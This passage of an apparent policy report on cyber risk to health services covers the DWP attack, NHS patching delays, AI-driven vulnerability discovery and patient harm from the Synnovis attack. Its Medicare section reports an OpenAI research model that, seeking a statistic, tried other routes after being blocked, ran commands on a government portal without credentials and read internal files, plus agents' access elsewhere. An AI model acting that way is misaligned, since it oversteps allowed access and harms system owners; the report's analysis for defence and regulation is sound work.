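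### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

The best-known of these cases is the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). Staff detected it on the night of Thursday 26 November and took a range of services offline as a precaution. On Friday the Prime Minister's office said it had no evidence of a malicious actor targeting other departments. On Saturday the DWP confirmed that someone had deliberately tried to gain unauthorised access (Pylas, 2026, *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*).

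People still received their pensions and benefits, but claimants lost access to online services. The department brought in 600 extra staff to answer its helplines. By early December it had restored the online platform for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, and warned that access might be intermittent. It plans to restore the other services in stages.

The government has not yet named the attackers or the tools they used. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* reports no evidence of customer data loss, but says investigators are still working out whether anyone accessed or removed information. The department notified the Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection, because some of the unavailable systems contain personal data, so the notification does not imply that data has been stolen.

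Burnham was inconsistent about the role of AI. LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* quotes him both as "confirming" that AI enabled the attack and as saying that the speed and nature of the activity "does indicate" this. The second statement gives the basis for the claim, an inference from how the attacker behaved. Speed alone would be weak evidence, because conventional automated tools are fast too. Investigators may know more than the Prime Minister told MPs. For now, an assessment could record the attack as deliberate and the use of AI as the government's early judgement.

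The case is relevant to hospitals partly because the department caused much of the disruption itself by choosing to disconnect its services. That was probably sensible, and the department can, where appropriate, backdate claims that people could not make online. A hospital that disconnected its laboratory as a precaution would have no such remedy for a patient who needed a result that night.

### Counting AI-assisted attacks on health organisations

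The available British figures are too broad to count AI-assisted attacks on health care. Burnham's comparison covers organisations of every kind. The Scottish Cyber Coordination Centre's *Scottish Cyber Activity Report 2026* (2026) counts 183 public sector incidents between 2018 and early 2026, including some at health bodies, but these range from minor website disruption to widespread ransomware. A health assessment needs a narrower count, taken from incident records at trusts and suppliers.

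That count would be useful only if it recorded how investigators knew that AI was involved. A developer's logs of the attacker's instructions to a model would be strong evidence, as would traces of an offensive framework on a seized or compromised computer. An inference from the speed of the attack, as in the DWP case, is weaker. If an assessment mixed these kinds of evidence together, the count could rise because investigators had become more willing to suspect AI. The count could also miss attacks in which criminals used a model in private, to write a convincing email or study stolen code, and left no sign of it on the victim's network.

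### The Medicare portal incident

An OpenAI model broke into a government health system in Australia in June 2026, according to the company's own records. No criminal or hostile state was directing it. OpenAI describes the incident and apologises in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes much of the detail.

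OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. It asked the model how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model was supposed to answer from published statistics but had difficulty finding the figure.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and messages to reconstruct what followed. The model first tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal that gives researchers aggregate figures about Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an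 account or a password. Still looking for the spending figure, it read internal files and source code, and it wrote a small test file.

OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records. In an email of 10 September, the company also reported no evidence of access to credentials, the passwords and keys that systems use to identify users, but in its statement of 28 September it listed credentials among the material the model had retrieved. The difference matters because defenders have to replace any credentials that an intruder may have seen.

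| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The model gains non-public access to the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
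| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, informs the Australian Signals Directorate and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, announces it | 97 |

The server remained open to the same kind of access for up to 88 days. Apparently nobody at either organisation knew what had happened for roughly the first 54 days. OpenAI then took about four more weeks to tell the agency, which took five days to confirm the flaw and close the portal. OpenAI found the incident only because it had begun reviewing old training and evaluation runs after its agents broke into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. Albanese said investigators would also examine why the government's systems had missed the breach.

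The same review found activity at three other public bodies, two of them concerned with health. OpenAI later said that its agents had found an exposed access key at the Victorian Department of Health and used it to query a reporting system, although it thought it unclear whether the information should have been accessible. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents had tried to bypass access controls and failed. OpenAI reported no access to individual medical records at either body. Its statement makes it hard to accept the deputy prime minister Richard Marles's earlier description of the interactions at all three bodies as apparently "entirely normal", reported in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

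Albanese called the breach "obviously unacceptable" and set up a taskforce, while Marles stressed that its impact was relatively minor. The minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer and better protected platform. OpenAI blocked live internet access in the research environments involved and expanded its monitoring. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models where these involved tool use, until it was confident in additional safeguards.

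On 10 November Albanese said that the government had accepted every recommendation of a rapid review. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the recommendations include creating a regulator that can impose penalties and requiring AI companies to report "misaligned behaviour or cyber incidents". Misaligned behaviour is conduct that departs from what a model's developers or users intended. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, officials will also consider making it an offence to fail to prevent such conduct. The federal police had not opened an investigation into the June incident because nobody had formally reported a crime.

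### A threat or an accident?

The Medicare incident had two of the three parts of a threat, capability and opportunity, but lacked the third, intent. The model found and used a flaw in a government server. It had live internet access, and the portal was public. But nobody at OpenAI wanted it to enter the server, and its task was to find a statistic.

The absence of hostile intent is a good reason to call the event an accident. Intelligence about criminal groups would have given no warning of it, and the prospect of arrest would have deterred nobody. OpenAI could have acted most directly, by restricting the model's internet access or noticing sooner what it was doing. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, argues in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026) that tests should examine the methods agents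 use as well as whether they complete their tasks, an approach safety engineers would recognise. Classifying the event as an accident also keeps the statistics useful, because readers would learn little about criminals or states from a total that mixed unintended intrusions with hostile ones.

The comparison with an ordinary accident is less convincing for the organisation that owns the server because the model, unlike a flood in a server room, tried other routes when it was blocked. After failing elsewhere, it moved on to the Medicare portal and found a way round the portal's restrictions. Its success depended on a flaw and on what it could reach, as a criminal's would have, so removing an old portal from the internet protects against both kinds of intruder. In the first hours of an intrusion, a hospital's security team may also be unable to tell whether a criminal, a state or a confused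 research agent is on the network, and would have to respond in the same way.

A health assessment should include AI agents without a hostile operator as a threat in its risk estimate, separate from criminals and states. Instead of intent, it can examine the tasks developers give these agents, the access they allow, and the number of agents running. That number matters in a way it does not for a spy agency, because a very rare failure could become a regular event across enough runs. OpenAI's review covered billions of training and evaluation runs. If two billion runs had access to outside systems and one in 100 million led to an intrusion, there would be 20 intrusions. Both figures are invented, and many of OpenAI's runs may have had no such access.

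The breach belongs in a health risk assessment even though it involved no patient records and did not interrupt care. The model ran commands and wrote a file on a live government system that its developer had never meant it to enter, and the harm was small partly because of what that server was used for. On a server that delivered blood results, a command that used up its memory or changed a setting could have stopped the service, whatever question the model was trying to answer. There is no evidence that the model damaged anything in June, but WannaCry had already shown that hospitals can be harmed without anyone intending to harm them.

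### Reporting near misses

Whether officials class such an event as a threat or an accident also affects who hears about it. Services Australia handled the Medicare breach as a security incident and rated its impact as low. A briefing for the minister on 18 September described the incident as classified and as having no regulatory implications. The agency's head of security planned to ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing without mutual consent. Confidentiality is reasonable until a flaw is fixed, but other health bodies with similar portals need to know what to look for.

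Health services already have a different tradition for clinical near misses, such as a nurse noticing the wrong drug before giving it to a patient. Although nobody was harmed, staff report what could have happened so that others can prevent it. By that standard, the Medicare breach was well worth reporting. But a system used only for safety reporting would have its own weakness if a report waited in a queue for later analysis while the server remained open. Defenders need to know about the flaw immediately, and the account of how the agent came to use it can follow.

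The UK's planned reporting duty would not be enough on its own. Ministers intend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to require reports of serious cyber incidents within 24 hours, but a victim can report only what it knows about. Services Australia did not know about the breach for 84 days. Even then, an incident it had rated as low impact might not have counted as serious. OpenAI knew first, so a duty that covers such cases has to apply to developers.

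OpenAI and Anthropic have both told Australia's parliament that they would welcome such a law, and acknowledged that notification is currently voluntary. A 24-hour limit, starting when OpenAI recorded the incident, would have brought the report forward by about four weeks, to 13 August at the latest. If the agency had still taken five days to respond, the server would have been open for about 60 days instead of 88. Most of the remaining delay would have been the time OpenAI took to notice the incident, which only better monitoring could have shortened.

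The duty would also need to cover corrections. The ministerial briefing of 18 September repeated that there was no evidence of access to credentials, ten days before OpenAI published a different account. A developer should be able to report quickly with incomplete information, but should have to update the report when it learns more. The recipient also matters. OpenAI's email sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox meant for tips from the public. A national cyber agency with a staffed reporting line could pass a warning to the right hospital sooner, including at a weekend.

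Penalties could discourage the reports that a near-miss system depends on. HeadTopics reports that Australia expects to give companies some protection if they report in time. This is a sensible compromise as long as it does not excuse a company that repeatedly ignores the same failure. Deciding what companies need not report is harder. If developers had to report every unsuccessful request to a health website, the important cases would be difficult to find. A workable rule might require a report whenever an agent gets past an access control at a health body, and whenever it tries to do so on a system that holds patient records or supports care. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach. It would have had to report the failed attempts at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare only if the system held patient records or supported care.

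## How exposed a national health system is

The flaw in the Medicare portal stayed open for up to 88 days, mainly because the agency that ran the portal did not know about it. Hospitals, by contrast, often know about a flaw and have a patch available from the maker, but cannot install it for weeks, or at all. An assessment has to cover both kinds of exposure.

### Why hospitals are slow to repair their systems

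The UK government classes technology as legacy if its supplier no longer supports it, it can't be updated, it is no longer cost-effective, or it otherwise carries too much risk. Legacy technology makes up about 28% of the total in central government and roughly 10% to 50% in NHS trusts, according to the UK government's *State of digital government review* (2025), as reported by TWinFM, a news site for facilities managers. These figures are only a rough guide to exposure, because some systems count as legacy because of their cost rather than poor security, and supported systems can also be exposed, as WannaCry showed.

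Replacing old systems is slow because other systems depend on them and because maintaining them takes money that could pay for replacements. *The NHS local technology spend report*, by the consultancy Baringa, finds that 65p of every pound of local technology spending keeps ageing systems running. City AM's *Taxpayers on the hook over ‘dangerously outdated’ government IT systems* reports that Guy's and St Thomas', a large London trust, lost two data centres in the 2022 heatwave and identified 371 legacy systems. Replacing one system a week would take about seven years.

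Medical devices add a delay to software updates that the hospital does not control. A scanner or an infusion pump usually contains an ordinary computer running other companies' software. The maker has to show that the device is safe with that software, so a hospital generally has to wait for the maker to test and release an update. A scanner may also stay in use for years after support for its operating system ended.

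A software fix can take several steps to reach a hospital's devices. Anthropic's Mythos model found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that billions of devices use the library and that its developers have fixed the flaw. If a medical device contains wolfSSL, its maker still has to build the fix into an update, and the hospital then has to install that update on every unit. The hospital may not know which of its devices contain the library. NHS England does not appear to publish a count of devices that only the maker can patch.

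Even when a patch is ready, installing it usually means restarting the machine. A laboratory analyser may run all night, and a ward cannot take its patient monitors out of use unless it has spares. Some caution is sensible, since a faulty patch can stop a service just as an attack can.

The delays are uneven because different organisations own the systems. Computer Weekly, citing the same government review, reports that England's 209 hospital and other secondary care bodies each buy their own infrastructure. Fixing one urgent flaw may therefore take 209 separate decisions, not counting those made by general practices, care homes and suppliers. Some organisations also lack basic information about their systems. NHS England's *Preparing the NHS for digital-by-default* reports that only three-quarters of providers in a 2025 self-assessment said they understood their technical debt, the accumulated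 work of replacing and repairing old systems. *Most NHS trusts lack digital experience monitoring* (Salivio, 2026) reports that in freedom of information responses gathered by Apogee, a technology supplier, 28% of trusts could not say how many IT outages they had had.

### How AI turns old weaknesses into present exposure

Hospitals have benefited for years from the fact that software flaws do little harm until someone finds them. *Advice on Anthropic’s Mythos Preview cybersecurity model* (O'Shea, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview found many flaws that were 10 or 20 years old, and one in the operating system OpenBSD that was 27 years old. Finding a flaw in supported software normally leads to a patch, which makes the computers running it safer. If nobody maintains the software any more, the flaw becomes known but stays open, which can make those computers less safe than before. A national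 cyber agency quoted by O'Shea warned in April that organisations with legacy systems might have few ways to respond.

Patches can help attackers too, because a patch shows what was wrong with the earlier version. Google's threat researchers think attackers may be using AI to study patches and public announcements so that they can exploit known flaws sooner. Greig (2026), in *Google*, describes a case in which an AI research agent found a flaw and the software company BeyondTrust disclosed it. Google saw one group exploiting the flaw within four days of the disclosure, and five more within a week. A hospital that takes a month to install a patch spends most of that month running software with a flaw that attackers can read about.

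ITPro reports that Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, blames "years of technical debt" and missing basic protections for the gaps that AI has exposed. This diagnosis is fair, but a trust cannot fix twenty years of accumulated problems in one year.

### The surge in recorded flaws

Security researchers and software companies record publicly known flaws in a shared catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that they had recorded more than 100,000 in 2026 by 18 November. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (APNIC, 2026) reports that by the middle of the year the count was already running more than 46% above the original forecast by FIRST, an association of incident response teams. In late September, experts were still projecting 96,000 for the whole year.

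Much of the increase comes from companies using AI to search their own products. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reports that Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in its July update, compared with 309 a year earlier. Google fixed 433 in one update to its Chrome browser, 401 of which it had found itself. Hospitals benefit from the makers finding these flaws first. Chrome largely updates itself, but someone has to test and install a patch for the database that a patient record system runs on.

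Attackers use only a small share of these flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of 2026. That was 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of newly published flaws grew by 45%. The exploited flaws equalled 1.4% of the number published, down from 2.7% in late 2023. This ratio is not the chance that attackers will use a given new flaw, because many of the 495 were older and some of this year's flaws will be exploited later.

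Google found 141 exploited flaws between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a monthly rate about two-thirds higher, but the US government's list of exploited flaws showed no rise by July. All these counts are small compared with 100,000, so a hospital could fix the exploited flaws first if it learned promptly which ones they were.

The evidence on speed is also mixed. Garrity found that the median time from a flaw's publication to evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. Alexander Leslie of the security firm Recorded Future told Business Standard that attackers now take 24 hours on average, down from 72. These figures are too far apart to describe the same set of flaws, so an assessment that quoted either would have to specify which flaws the figure covers. Garrity also found that attackers were already using 23% of the exploited flaws by the day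 of publication, so even a hospital that patched those flaws at once could have been too late.

### Flaws that AI has found and nobody has fixed

The published flaws are only part of the backlog. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to Mythos to search for flaws. It also scans open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and by 2 November 2026 Anthropic had counted 37,966 findings there. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 of these as fixed. Since September, that number had risen by 15, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the software's maintainers had received another 4,866 findings that were not marked as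 fixed.

The figure of 217 understates how many flaws have been patched. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked it against Anthropic's dashboard, which counts 629 patched flaws, whether or not the maintainers replied to the report. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws, so maintainers had patched about 12% of them, rather than the 4% that the ledger implies. The 12% figure is more useful to a hospital, which needs to know whether a patch exists.

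The remaining findings are not all dangerous either. Outside firms had checked only about 6,400 of them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, assessed 25 of 34 published reports and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has an interest in the argument that finding flaws is less valuable than ranking them, but Anthropic itself says human checking is the bottleneck.

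The rise in duplicates in the ledger, from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, is more worrying. Some may be repeats within Anthropic's own scans, but VulnCheck thinks other people are finding the same flaws while the reports are pending. If so, an attacker with a similar model could find them too. Hospitals face a further delay after a maintainer fixes a flaw, because product makers and suppliers must then pass the fix on.

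### How patching speed affects exposure

A simple calculation shows how much difference faster attackers make. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a health service has many computers with the same flaw, and each day it patches a constant share of those still unpatched, so that the mean wait is *m* days. An exploit, meaning a working way to use the flaw, appears on day *t*. By then the share still unpatched is e^(−t/m), and each of those computers will wait another *m* days on average. The average exposure per computer is therefore:

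*m* × e^(−t/m)

If patching takes a mean of 30 days and an exploit appears on day 5, about 85% of the computers are still unpatched that day, and 85% of 30 days is about 25 days.

| Mean patching time | Average exposure, exploit on day 5 | Average exposure, exploit on day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 25.4 days | 29.0 days |
| 15 days | 10.7 days | 14.0 days |
| 3 days | 0.6 days | 2.1 days |

The slow organisation in the first row was already exposed for most of the month, so it gains far more from patching faster than it loses to faster attackers. An exploit that arrives four days sooner adds less than four days of exposure, while halving the patching time removes almost 15. An organisation that patches in three days is much safer, but its exposure nearly quadruples when the exploit comes on day 1, so faster attackers reduce the best-run trusts' advantage.

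Doubling the number of flaws can have a larger effect. If attackers exploit ten flaws a year, each from day 5, a computer in the slow organisation accumulates 254 days of exposure, counting each flaw separately. With 20 flaws the total is 508 days if patching takes no longer. But if the same staff have twice as many patches to install and the mean wait rises to 60 days, the total is about 1,100 days, more than four times the original. The health service can avoid much of this by installing patches for exploited flaws first and letting the others wait.

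The calculation is based on every computer eventually getting its patch, but many medical devices never do. If five machines in every hundred can never be patched and an exploit appears on day 5, those five contribute 1,800 days of exposure over a year and the other 95 contribute about 2,400. If the hospital halves its patching time, the 95 contribute only about 1,000 days, and the five unpatchable machines account for almost two-thirds of the total. Separating those five from the rest of the network would then achieve more than further spending on patching.

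### What the Data Security and Protection Toolkit measures

England's main measure of security across the health service is the Data Security and Protection Toolkit (DSPT). In September 2024 NHS England changed the version for trusts and other large bodies to follow the National Cyber Security Centre's Cyber Assessment Framework, which judges whether an organisation achieves stated security outcomes and leaves it some choice over how to achieve them. NHS England's *Data Security and Protection Toolkit 2024-25 for large NHS Organisations* divides the toolkit into 47 outcomes, each with up to three levels: not achieved, partially achieved and achieved. NHS England sets the level it expects for each outcome, and an organisation that reaches all of them receives the status "Standards Met".

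In the letter to boards, Wechsler picked out seven "foundational" outcomes for submissions up to 30 June 2026, as those with the greatest effect on resilience:

- **Asset management:** an up-to-date inventory of hardware, software and data, with an owner for each item.
- **Supply chain:** a register of the suppliers that support essential functions, with security terms in their contracts.
- **Identity and access:** a second proof of identity for remote and administrator access, and a review of access rights every quarter.
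- **Vulnerability management:** regular scans, deadlines for repairs, and time limits on exceptions.
- **Backups:** protected copies of essential data, and tests that staff can restore them.
- **Security monitoring:** central collection of logs from computers, networks and cloud services.
- **Incident response:** a plan that staff have tested and that covers long outages.

The choice is sensible, and the first and fourth outcomes concern exposure directly. But the letter requires each organisation to set its own deadlines for repair. A trust that allows seven days and one that allows 60 could both comply, although that difference would matter more than almost anything else in the return. NHS England planned to add national policies on urgent alerts and other subjects from September 2026 and to tighten the requirements each year until 2030.

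### Whether self-assessment can show real exposure

Independent assessors test samples of the evidence behind trusts' DSPT submissions, according to NHS England's *Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF)-aligned Data Security and Protection Toolkit (DSPT)*. To check a control on laptops, for example, an assessor would ask for a list of every laptop, with evidence that the list was complete, and examine a proportion of them. This is a good test of whether a trust does what it reports, but it is less likely to find problems on forgotten machines, which are unlikely to be on the list and are often the least protected.

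The published status is much less informative than the assessment behind it, because NHS England shows the public only a label and a date for each organisation. An organisation that falls short can still be labelled "Approaching Standards" if it agrees an improvement plan. East of England Ambulance Service's *Data security and protection toolkit 2023-24*, which concerns the previous version of the toolkit, records a change from "Standards Not Met" to "Approaching Standards" after national teams approved its plan. A credible plan deserves recognition, but this means the label can improve before the organisation's security does.

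A high score can also hide a weakness, and a single weakness is enough for an attacker. A hospital trust in Liverpool met the standard on 38 of 41 outcomes, but an internal audit set out improvements needed in vulnerability management, supply chain and identity checks, according to HTN's *University Hospitals of Liverpool Group significant progress on DSPT requirements*.

NHS England does not appear to have published a national summary of the results. For the nearest figure, HSJ's *FDP trusts failed to meet data security requirements* found that almost a third of trusts using the Federated Data Platform, a national system for combining hospital data, were not meeting minimum security standards. This is a useful warning about compliance, but it does not show how many machines in those trusts an attacker could reach.

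The yearly timetable is also a problem, because a return showing that a trust had a good process for handling flaws in June cannot show how it coped with later ones. The US vulnerability database had recorded about 45,000 flaws for 2026 by late July, and the CVE total passed 100,000 by mid-November, so more than half of the year's flaws to that point appeared after the June deadline.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NHS Trusts Fail Government Cybersecurity Tests*, an older National Audit Office (NAO) report found that 204 trusts averaged 63% in independent on-site assessments with a pass mark of 100%, and only one had passed. Those assessments used a different standard, so the results cannot show whether trusts have improved since. The NAO's *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly* reports that independent reviewers found significant gaps in 58 critical central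 government systems, and that officials did not know how vulnerable at least 228 legacy systems were. The NAO published those totals without telling attackers which systems to try, and a health service could do the same.

### Measures a national assessment should report

The assessment should report how long reachable systems stay vulnerable and use the Data Security and Protection Toolkit (DSPT) to help explain why. Six measures would cover most of this.

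| Measure | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Share of known devices that central monitoring covers | How much of the health service the other figures describe |
| Days taken to patch exploited flaws: the median, the slowest tenth, and the share still open after 30 days | Whether a good average hides machines that nobody repairs |
| Days for which internet-facing systems had an exploited flaw | The exposure that an outside attacker can use first |
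| Unsupported systems and devices that only the maker can patch, by clinical service, and how many are on separate networks | Where faster patching will not help |
| Days that device makers take to release a tested patch | How much of the delay the hospital cannot control |
| Results of independent tests, beside the status from self-assessment | How far the self-assessments are reliable |

NHS England may already hold much of the data for the second and third. According to Gill, its operations centre monitors devices through Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, and software of this kind can usually identify missing updates as well as intruders. NHS England's *Cyber Assurance Service* describes centrally funded technical checks, offered to trusts, that could supply some of the independent results. Medical devices would need a separate survey because many cannot run monitoring software.

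The number of flaws found and the number of patches installed would be poor measures of exposure, because both would have risen in 2026 whether or not hospitals became safer. A single national average would also mislead, since it could improve while a few trusts with very old equipment were in serious danger.

Reporting exposure by clinical service would help NHS England decide which cyber security work to do first. *Board Committee updates* (Bailie, 2026) reports that the national programme to speed up this work covered many actions without clear priorities, and that a board committee had asked for a plan limited to the urgent and important ones. If the figures showed that a region's blood laboratories had the longest exposure and its payroll systems the shortest, the programme would have a reason to start with the laboratories.

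## How cyber attacks harm patients

To decide which services to secure first, NHS England would need to know what happens to patients when each one stops. A blood laboratory and a payroll system may be equally easy to attack, but a hospital can manage far longer without payroll than without blood results. Most of the research on these effects is recent, and studies seem to disagree about whether WannaCry caused deaths and whether an attack on one hospital harms patients at others nearby.

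### From a failed system to an injured patient

Ransomware usually harms patients indirectly, by taking away information or equipment that clinicians need. Clinicians then have to wait, work from memory or send patients elsewhere, and some patients get worse as a result.

When a patient arrives with chest pain, doctors normally test the blood for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) includes an account of an attack that delayed this result by four hours. During such a delay, a patient who is having a heart attack may go without treatment that would limit the damage. The delay can also harm other patients, because people who are not having a heart attack occupy emergency beds that others need while they wait for the result.

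The table sets out the main routes to injury that their review describes.

| What fails | What staff can no longer do | How a patient may come to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Patient records | Check allergies, current medicines and earlier scans | A nurse gives a drug the patient is allergic to; a surgeon operates on the wrong part of the spine |
| Laboratory and imaging | Get results quickly or supply blood for a major haemorrhage | Doctors diagnose a stroke or heart attack too late, or a patient bleeds for longer |
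| Emergency department systems | Accept ambulances safely | The patient travels further and reaches a crowded hospital |
| Treatment systems | Give radiotherapy or chemotherapy, or operate as planned | A tumour grows back between doses; a minor injury becomes inoperable |
| Telephones, pagers, alarms and door controls | Summon or reach a colleague in an emergency | A patient deteriorates before help arrives |

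The workarounds that staff use when systems are down can also put patients at risk. Clinicians who had lost a chemotherapy platform reconstructed doses from memory, and laboratory staff reported more specimens with the wrong name or case number. A hospital in Dax, France, lost the system that recorded which surgical instruments it had sterilised. It cancelled operations because nobody could prove that the instruments were safe.

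Stolen data can harm patients even if their care continues. In Finland, a hacker obtained therapy notes from the company Vastaamo and blackmailed the patients, which contributed to one patient's suicide. Attackers can also interfere with stored supplies. In November 2026, they changed the temperature setting from −30°C to 110°C on freezers holding French blood plasma. TechRadar's *Hackers target French blood banks in latest freezer attack* (2026) reports that the change was spotted quickly.

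### Patients who cannot wait and patients who depend on technology

Minutes or hours can decide the outcome for people with a stroke, a cardiac arrest, sepsis or major injuries. An attack endangers them immediately, and much depends on whether another hospital can treat them soon enough. Reaching one in time is harder in rural areas. Straw and colleagues cite a US finding that the nearest working hospital was four to seven times further away when ransomware hit a rural hospital than when it hit an urban one.

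Other patients are at risk because their care depends on a device, a machine or a prescription. Someone with diabetes may lose the readings from a glucose sensor, someone with asthma may be unable to collect an inhaler, and someone halfway through radiotherapy may miss doses. They may be well on the day of the attack, but the harm builds up over days or weeks, often at home, where hospital staff do not see it. Some later need emergency care. A patient with uncontrolled diabetes, for example, can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and arrive at a hospital where staff are still working on paper.

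Cyber attacks can quickly disrupt planned cancer care. In one study in the review, visits for infusions, which include chemotherapy, initially fell by 63% after an attack, and outpatient visits overall fell by 41%. Doctors rationed chemotherapy, giving priority to patients with worsening pain or organs close to failing.

If a hospital restored its emergency department in a day and its prescribing system in three weeks, it would protect most of the patients who cannot wait for care but could fail many of those who depend on technology. A count of deaths in the first week would miss most of the harm to the second group. An assessment should therefore state how many patients use each service and how long they can safely manage without it.

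The review is a better guide to the kinds of harm than to how common they are. Straw and colleagues found 59 studies of attacks in 13 countries and extracted 132 harms from them. They took another 184 from Reddit posts, for a total of 316. The total includes disruptions that clinicians judged to be a risk to safety, so it is not a count of injured patients. Forty of the 59 studies were qualitative, and nobody could check the Reddit posts against medical records. One post alleges that a baby died because staff mistook the mother's heart rate for the baby's.

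Official records probably also miss some harm. Staff normally report adverse events through a computer system, which the attack may have disabled, and some said on Reddit that they feared losing their jobs if they reported problems. The usual hospital statistics may also be too coarse to show the harm. One of the more rigorous studies in the review compared years with and without an attack and found no difference in deaths, length of stay or severity of injury, but a yearly average could easily fail to show the effect of a few bad weeks.

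### The Synnovis attack

The best-documented British case began on 3 June 2024, when the Russia-based criminal group Qilin attacked Synnovis, which runs laboratories for hospitals and general practices in south-east London. The attack on this one supplier disrupted two large hospital trusts, King's College Hospital and Guy's and St Thomas', and left many London practices unable to order blood tests.

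Before many operations, surgeons need blood tests and matched blood in case the patient bleeds. Without a fully working laboratory, the hospitals used more type O blood than usual, according to NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024). Type O is the safest choice when staff cannot quickly match blood to a patient, but supply is limited. The hospitals therefore had to postpone operations even though their surgeons and theatres were available.

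NHS England published weekly figures for the two trusts. Digital Health's *Thousands of appointments postponed since Synnovis cyber attack* (2024) reports the figures for the second week, and Healthcare Management's *NHS England London gives update on cyber attack* reports those for the eleventh.

| Week of the attack | Procedures postponed | Outpatient appointments postponed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (3–9 June) | 814 | about 900 |
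| 2 (10–16 June) | 320 | 1,294 |
| 8 (22–28 July) | 52 | 1,074 |
| 11 (12–18 August) | 3 | 29 |
| 16 (16–22 September) | 5 | 6 |
| Total for all 16 weeks | 1,710 | 10,152 |

Almost half of the postponed procedures fell in the first week. Outpatient appointments took much longer to recover, probably because the hospitals gave their limited laboratory capacity to surgical patients first. The total of nearly 12,000 is far higher than Infosecurity Magazine's figure of 1,500, which may be an early count. NHS England cautions that its figures are unvalidated management information, so they could be slightly wrong.

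The total also gives equal weight to very different losses. Of the 320 procedures postponed in the second week, 111 were cancer treatments. In the week of 8 to 14 July, only two of the 71 postponed procedures were for cancer, so the hospitals had apparently learned to protect the most urgent work. The hospitals also diverted 46 organs to other trusts in the second week. Other patients could still benefit from those organs, but the patients in south-east London may have had to wait for another.

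Synnovis had to rebuild its core systems. According to NHS England, Synnovis laboratories used more than 60 of them. Testing for general practices in Bexley, Lewisham and Greenwich did not return to the company until 15 August, 73 days after the attack.

In June 2025 King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack. BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* (2025) quotes the trust as saying that its investigation found several contributing factors, including "a long wait for a blood test result" caused by the attack. The trust did not give the patient's age or the date of death. Its statement supports the conclusion that the attack contributed to the death, but does not establish that the patient would otherwise have lived.

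The death was one finding of a wider review of harm, which covered three hospital trusts, primary care in six boroughs and two mental health trusts, according to Patient Safety Learning (2025). The BBC, citing the Health Service Journal, reports that nearly 600 incidents were linked to the attack and that patient care suffered in 170 of them. Reviewers classed one case as severe harm, 14 as moderate and the rest as low. It is unclear whether the severe case was that of the patient who died.

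Dividing the 170 cases by the number of postponements would not give a reliable rate of harm. The review included general practice and mental health patients, whom the postponement figures leave out. It may also have come too early to detect harm to some cancer patients, since a delay of several weeks may affect survival only years later. Still, few of the cases were severe, and most postponements did not lead to any serious injury that reviewers could identify, so an assessment should not count all 12,000 postponements as injuries.

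Saif Abed, whose call for a published assessment began the debate in England, thinks deaths get too much attention. According to SC Media, he sees worse clinical outcomes among survivors as the real issue after an attack. The Synnovis figures support him, with 169 or 170 recorded cases of harm and one confirmed death. Deaths are still useful for research because hospitals record them reliably even when their other systems fail.

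The attack was still having effects two years later. Qilin had published more than 400 gigabytes of stolen data, and Synnovis took almost 18 months to finish working out whose it was. Computer Weekly's *Scale of Synnovis breach widens as Essex NHS Trust comes forward* reports that Bedfordshire Hospitals had recently found data on just under 30,000 of its patients among the stolen files. Bedfordshire and Essex are both outside south-east London, so the breach affected people whose treatment the attack may never have interrupted.

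### Deaths among patients already in hospital

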